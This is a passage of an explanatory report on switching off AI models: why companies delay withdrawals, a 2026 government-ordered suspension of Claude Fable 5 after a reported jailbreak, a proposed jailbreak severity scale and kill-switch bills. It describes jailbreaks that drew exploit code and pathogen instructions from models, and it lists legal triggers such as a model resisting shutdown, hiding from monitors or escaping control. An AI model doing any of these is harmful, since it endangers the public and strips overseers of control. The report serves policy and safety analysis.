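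OpenAI didn't plan to bring back searchable chats, which Stuckey called a "short-lived experiment" that had created too many opportunities for accidental sharing. X presented its January limits as new restrictions and gave no conditions for lifting them.

### Why switches come late

A company that suspects a fault has to compare the cost of stopping with the cost of carrying on. If stopping costs *C* an hour, the fault would cause harm worth *H* an hour, and *p* is the probability that the fault is real, stopping is worthwhile when

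*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a feature earns $10,000 an hour, and a suspected fault would do $100,000 of harm an hour. Switching it off is worthwhile once the company is more than 10% sure the fault is real. But if only $20,000 of the harm falls on the company, and it ignores everyone else's losses, it will wait until it is more than 50% sure.

Apple had this kind of incentive because its false summaries appeared beside the logos of news organisations, so much of the damage fell on the reputations of the BBC and other publishers. After a complaint in December, Apple only promised labels. It suspended the summaries in January after a wave of bad publicity, which may have changed its response because criticism of Apple increased its own share of the harm.

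Switching off a model causes more disruption as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it generated false information. Few customers could have built anything important on them by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products use. A shutdown would break those products, and their owners might switch permanently to a competitor.

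Contracts can give a developer a financial reason to restore a dangerous model early. If the developer has promised 99.9% availability, a one-day shutdown uses up 33 months' worth of permitted downtime, and it may owe its customers refunds. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing an exception for emergencies into the contract. They also suggest that developers could set up a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do, to cover part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The club would need rules to stop careless members from passing on the cost of their mistakes.

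Companies acting in good faith may also delay a shutdown because the evidence is unclear. A handful of false headlines doesn't show how often a feature fails, and Anthropic needed weeks to find the bugs behind its users' complaints in 2025. Security teams sometimes deliberately wait before blocking an attacker so they can learn who it is and how to keep it out. That may be reasonable when the attacker is only looking around, but not when the delay could help someone design a weapon.

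Some delays also protect users, and a company that remembers the protests over GPT-4o may hesitate to withdraw another model. But fear of more protests is a poor reason to keep a dangerous function running, especially if the company can turn off only that function.

### When stopping is dangerous

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could cost lives in some industries. Suppose an ambulance service receives 60 calls an hour. Its dispatchers can handle 70 with a model's help but only 40 without it. If the developer shuts the model down for two hours, 40 callers will be waiting at the end. Once the model is back, the dispatchers can reduce the queue by only ten an hour, so clearing it takes another four hours.

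The developer can reduce this danger by warning safety-critical customers first and leaving the model on for them while they switch to a fallback, but they then keep using a faulty model in the meantime. In the hypothetical incident with the hacked requests, the automatic limit exempts a small group of essential users, who keep receiving unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests until the security team shuts everything down. An ambulance service might be safer with slow dispatchers than with a model that is wrong that often. The developer and the customer should decide beforehand which kinds of fault justify switching the model off immediately, because they won't have time during the incident.

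Attackers can also exploit an exemption. In another of the paper's scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to write attacks that get past a stronger model's safeguards, and the stronger model starts giving out instructions for dangerous pathogens. Its developer considers keeping the model available to approved customers but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it cuts off everyone at once and helps safety-critical customers move to weaker systems or human operators.

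Customers can fall back on human operators only if they still have people who know the work. A customer that has dismissed its operators, or hasn't let them practise for a year, may have no safe fallback. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to require fallback plans in their contracts. They add that in some areas, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to depend on a fallback.

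## Who can order a model shut off, and what did the Fable 5 suspension show?

Google, Apple, OpenAI and xAI decided for themselves when to withdraw a faulty feature, but in June 2026 the US government forced the decision on Anthropic. Three days after Claude Fable 5 became available, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep it from all foreigners because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic switched the model off for everybody. It thought the jailbreak was minor but had no clear procedure for disputing its seriousness. Congress had never written a law for such an order, and the industry had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was.

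### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

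The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. It left its other models running. That evening Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model was still answering at 9:57 p.m. Two minutes later the script received an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8. Access ended, at least for him, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

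Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. On June 26 the government approved its return to vetted American organisations, which numbered more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Anthropic was still working with officials on access to Mythos 5 for its remaining partners, including those abroad.

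### Amazon's warning and the government's reasons

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised security concerns with senior officials before the restrictions, according to Baltimore Star's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Jassy personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued the directive.

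Officials decided what to do with Amazon's warning, so Tech Times' headline goes too far by calling Amazon "now regulator" as well as an investor and a cloud host. As an investor, Amazon could also expect to lose money if Anthropic withdrew its best product, which makes a cynical motive less likely. Still, we know Jassy's reasons only from press reports, and Amazon has too many ties to Anthropic to substitute for an independent examiner.

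The government's public account was short. Bove reports that the administration cited national security and said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before June 12, the government tried persuasion before issuing an order.

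### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not limit an attacker who could use any of the others.

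Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get its product back. It reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement is surprising because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose letter had just restricted the product, but we are relying on Anthropic's account of it.

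The comparison with weaker models shows that these particular answers added little, but a researcher who wants to demonstrate a jailbreak safely may well choose an easy target. Officials needed to know whether the same technique would also unlock things that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't, because in its view the technique reached only requests in the classifiers' safety margin, which are probably harmless.

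On the first evening, neither Anthropic nor the government could be sure the other was looking at the same evidence. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Willison quoted Anthropic's statement that night as saying it had reviewed "the report", but the version now on Anthropic's site has "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive".

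A short pause based on limited evidence can be reasonable when a model hacks better than almost any human expert. But Anthropic already had its first comparison with other models on June 12. The suspension still lasted 18 days, even as more such evidence weakened the case for it and its downsides kept growing.

Anthropic also argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Every safeguard now in use has some narrow jailbreak, so if any jailbreak justified a recall, every model could be recalled. But the government never stated its rule. It may have meant that any bypass is unacceptable in a model with Mythos-level hacking abilities, which in June would have covered few models besides Anthropic's. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within a year, and the narrower rule would then have covered those too.

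### A fast switch and a slow restart

OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, whereas Anthropic stopped Fable 5 in four and a half. Anthropic probably spent most of those four and a half hours reading the letter and deciding how to comply, because blocking the model is quick.

The order was poorly matched to the danger because it restricted access by nationality. An American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a nurse in Toronto could not. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, the restriction was even less precise in practice. Restricting what the model did would have fit the danger better. Anthropic already had classifiers that passed suspicious security requests to Opus 4.8, and it could have broadened them for a few days to catch nearly all security work. People who used Fable 5 to draft contracts or plan lessons would have noticed no change. But this wouldn't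 have satisfied the directive, which limited who could use the model.

The directive may also have slowed the repair, because any foreign employee who worked on Fable 5's safeguards would have lost access to the model.

Under a 99.9% availability target, an 18-day suspension uses up about 50 years of permitted downtime. Many customers could switch to Opus 4.8, but programs that requested Fable 5 by name would have received an error, as Willison's script did, until somebody edited them. Some businesses prefer an error to an answer from a model they haven't tested, so a developer could let each customer choose in advance whether to receive an error or use another model.

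To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier in close cooperation with the government. The classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Someone who keeps trying may still get through, but Anthropic says the model would then give too little detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other jailbreaks.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it flags one, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic didn't publish the increase in false alarms. If it were one request in 200, a programmer who made 100 requests in a day would have a 39% chance of at least one extra interruption. Programmers using Fable 5 therefore faced a higher chance of interruption so that Anthropic could close a gap that, by its own account, exposed only routine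 defensive work. Anthropic promised to make the classifier more precise.

It isn't clear what the government required before lifting the controls. CAISI's tests served as the outside check that O'Brien and colleagues recommend, but neither side had published a standard for the repair in advance. Without one, a company can't know when it has done enough, and the public can't tell whether officials ended the suspension because the model was safer or because they had reached a deal.

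### What it meant for customers

Users of Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, got no notice before its suspension. A developer may promise six months' warning before retiring a model, but that doesn't help users when a government orders the model shut off the same day. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) argues that every organisation needs a plan for such a shutdown. A second supplier is an obvious precaution, but an American one might receive the same order.

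*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that developers and their customers may now need internal controls on the nationality of the people who use AI. A bank can check its own employees' passports, but it would find it much harder to check the nationality of everyone who uses the assistant on its website.

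If Anthropic had verified its users' nationalities beforehand, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. But it would have had to collect identity documents from a huge number of people in case it ever received such an order. That doesn't seem worthwhile for a general chatbot, though it may make sense for a tool that finds security flaws, whose users already expect some vetting.

### A score for jailbreaks

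After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic's proposal, published on June 30, rates each jailbreak on four criteria. Two of them, capability gain and breadth, measure what an attacker gets, and the other two measure how soon that could become a real attack.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
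|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker or widely available tools can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | The technique works only for narrow targets | It works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

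The Amazon technique would have scored low on capability gain, based on Anthropic's tests. If there had been an agreed scale, officials who disputed that score could have named the criterion they thought Anthropic had got wrong, and both sides could have run a test to settle it.

The June proposal had no formula for combining the four scores, and the formula affects how urgent a jailbreak looks. If each score runs from 0 to 3, a jailbreak that anyone can find and use, but that gives an attacker almost nothing new, might score 0, 1, 3 and 3. A universal jailbreak that only a few specialists could find and use might score 3, 3, 1 and 1. Adding the scores gives 7 and 8, which makes the two look about equally urgent. Multiplying them gives 0 and 9, which seems much more accurate.

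Jailbreak scores will also change, so someone has to keep rescoring old jailbreaks. A technique known to only a few researchers may spread across the internet within a day, and a capability gain that looks large may become small within months as ordinary models catch up.

For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Most governments would want to act well before that. The proposal also doesn't commit Anthropic to switching a model off at any score, and the companies drafting the scale make some of the products it would be used to rate. A government could adopt the four criteria and still set its own threshold for acting.

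Anthropic made other changes that should get evidence to the right people sooner. It promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It also planned a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme on the security platform HackerOne where researchers can submit their findings.

### An export law as an off switch

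The government never published the directive, so outside lawyers had to work out its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity the department finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department does this fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, in letters about specific buyers.

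According to Just Security, no earlier order had covered every foreigner in the world. The order could apply to foreigners inside the United States because American export rules treat giving them controlled technology as a kind of export. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 law from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court.

Secrecy made the motive hard to judge. In February the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reports speculation that the government was now targeting Anthropic again. The dispute gives people a reason to suspect this but isn't evidence of it, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. Just Security suggests the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what would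 resolve it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness.

Anthropic wrote in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process, set out in law by Congress and based on technical facts.

### Laws and bills written for the purpose

An EU law already covers withdrawing a model, and members of Congress have proposed two others. The three differ most in who decides and what has to happen first.

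| Power | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive, used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | No published test for AI models | Immediately | No clear procedure |
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | No fixed timetable | EU courts |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has occurred | On the secretary's order | Petition to the secretary, then a federal court |
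| Kennedy bill | The developer | The developer's own judgement | When the developer chooses | None needed |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began on August 2, 2026, too late for the Fable 5 case. Before making such a request, the Commission can demand documents, test the model and hold a formal dialogue in which the developer offers binding commitments. This process would have suited Amazon's report, because more tests could show how far the technique reached, but it would be much less suitable during an attack.

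On July 23, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would cover AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. Such companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Lieu and Moran call this a "deployment-corrections framework", the same term O'Brien and colleagues use.

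The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding what it is doing from monitors or escaping its developer's control. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. Incidents during red teaming or other structured tests don't count.

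The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 case, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Yet the bill would probably not have authorised a shutdown in June, because a jailbreak isn't on its list of triggers and nobody had reported any deaths or damage from this one. Arguing that a jailbroken model is out of control because it pursues a goal its developer didn't intend would stretch the bill's definition. If Congress wants the government to act on a dangerous jailbreak before anyone uses it, the bill needs another trigger, which could be based on a severity score.

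The bill's appeal procedure is a clear improvement on what happened in June. A company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary, who would then have five days to reply. If the Fable 5 directive had been an order under this bill, Anthropic could have had an answer by June 19, 11 days before the controls ended. But the model would have stayed off in the meantime, and the official who gave the order would also have judged the petition. If the secretary doesn't reply in time, the petition fails. A company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

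The bill would also require the company to preserve the model's weights and logs, and to tell users about the order as far as practicable. The department would have to verify that the company had complied and report its reasons to Congress. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The maximum penalty would ruin a firm with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A firm with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay while it fought the order, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

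Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to build a kill switch, but the developer would be responsible for using it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the committee as a delay. Lieu and Moran's cost and revenue thresholds would address much of Paul's objection by exempting smaller companies.

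Under Kennedy's bill, Fable 5 would presumably have stayed on, because Anthropic saw no reason to withdraw it. That might have been the right result in June, but the bill wouldn't help when a developer is wrong about its own model or can't afford to stop. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as saying that companies' incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even a simple one.

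Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a design in which every data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. A government could then stop a model even if its developer refused. But a broken connection could also stop models that hospitals depend on, and anyone who seized control of the signal could shut down the whole industry.

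None of these bills seemed close to passing in the autumn. Hall reported that Lieu and Moran's bill was still in committee on September 15. Paul's objection blocked only the fast track for Kennedy's bill, and Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged in mid-September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

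### California and Britain

In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) reported that state agencies had until November 16 to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for frontier models. The order does not give anyone the power to shut a model down.

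Newsom also appointed four outside experts to advise on the recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists the proposals under consideration, including one to require companies to develop a kill switch and another to place independent assessors inside frontier developers to verify their safety frameworks and evaluations. In June, such assessors might have told both sides how serious Amazon's finding was without relying on Anthropic's word. Making either proposal binding would probably take a new law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision is likely to fall to his successor.

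*Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on September 3 that members of the House of Lords had called for a kill switch on powerful AI systems used in Britain, describing it as a "vital safety net". The government had rejected such calls by September 14. The headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) includes the objection that Britain would still be at the mercy of systems "created in the US". A British switch could stop people in Britain from using a model without stopping an American company from building it. But British users had already lost Fable 5 for 18 days because of an order from Washington, over which the British government had no authority.
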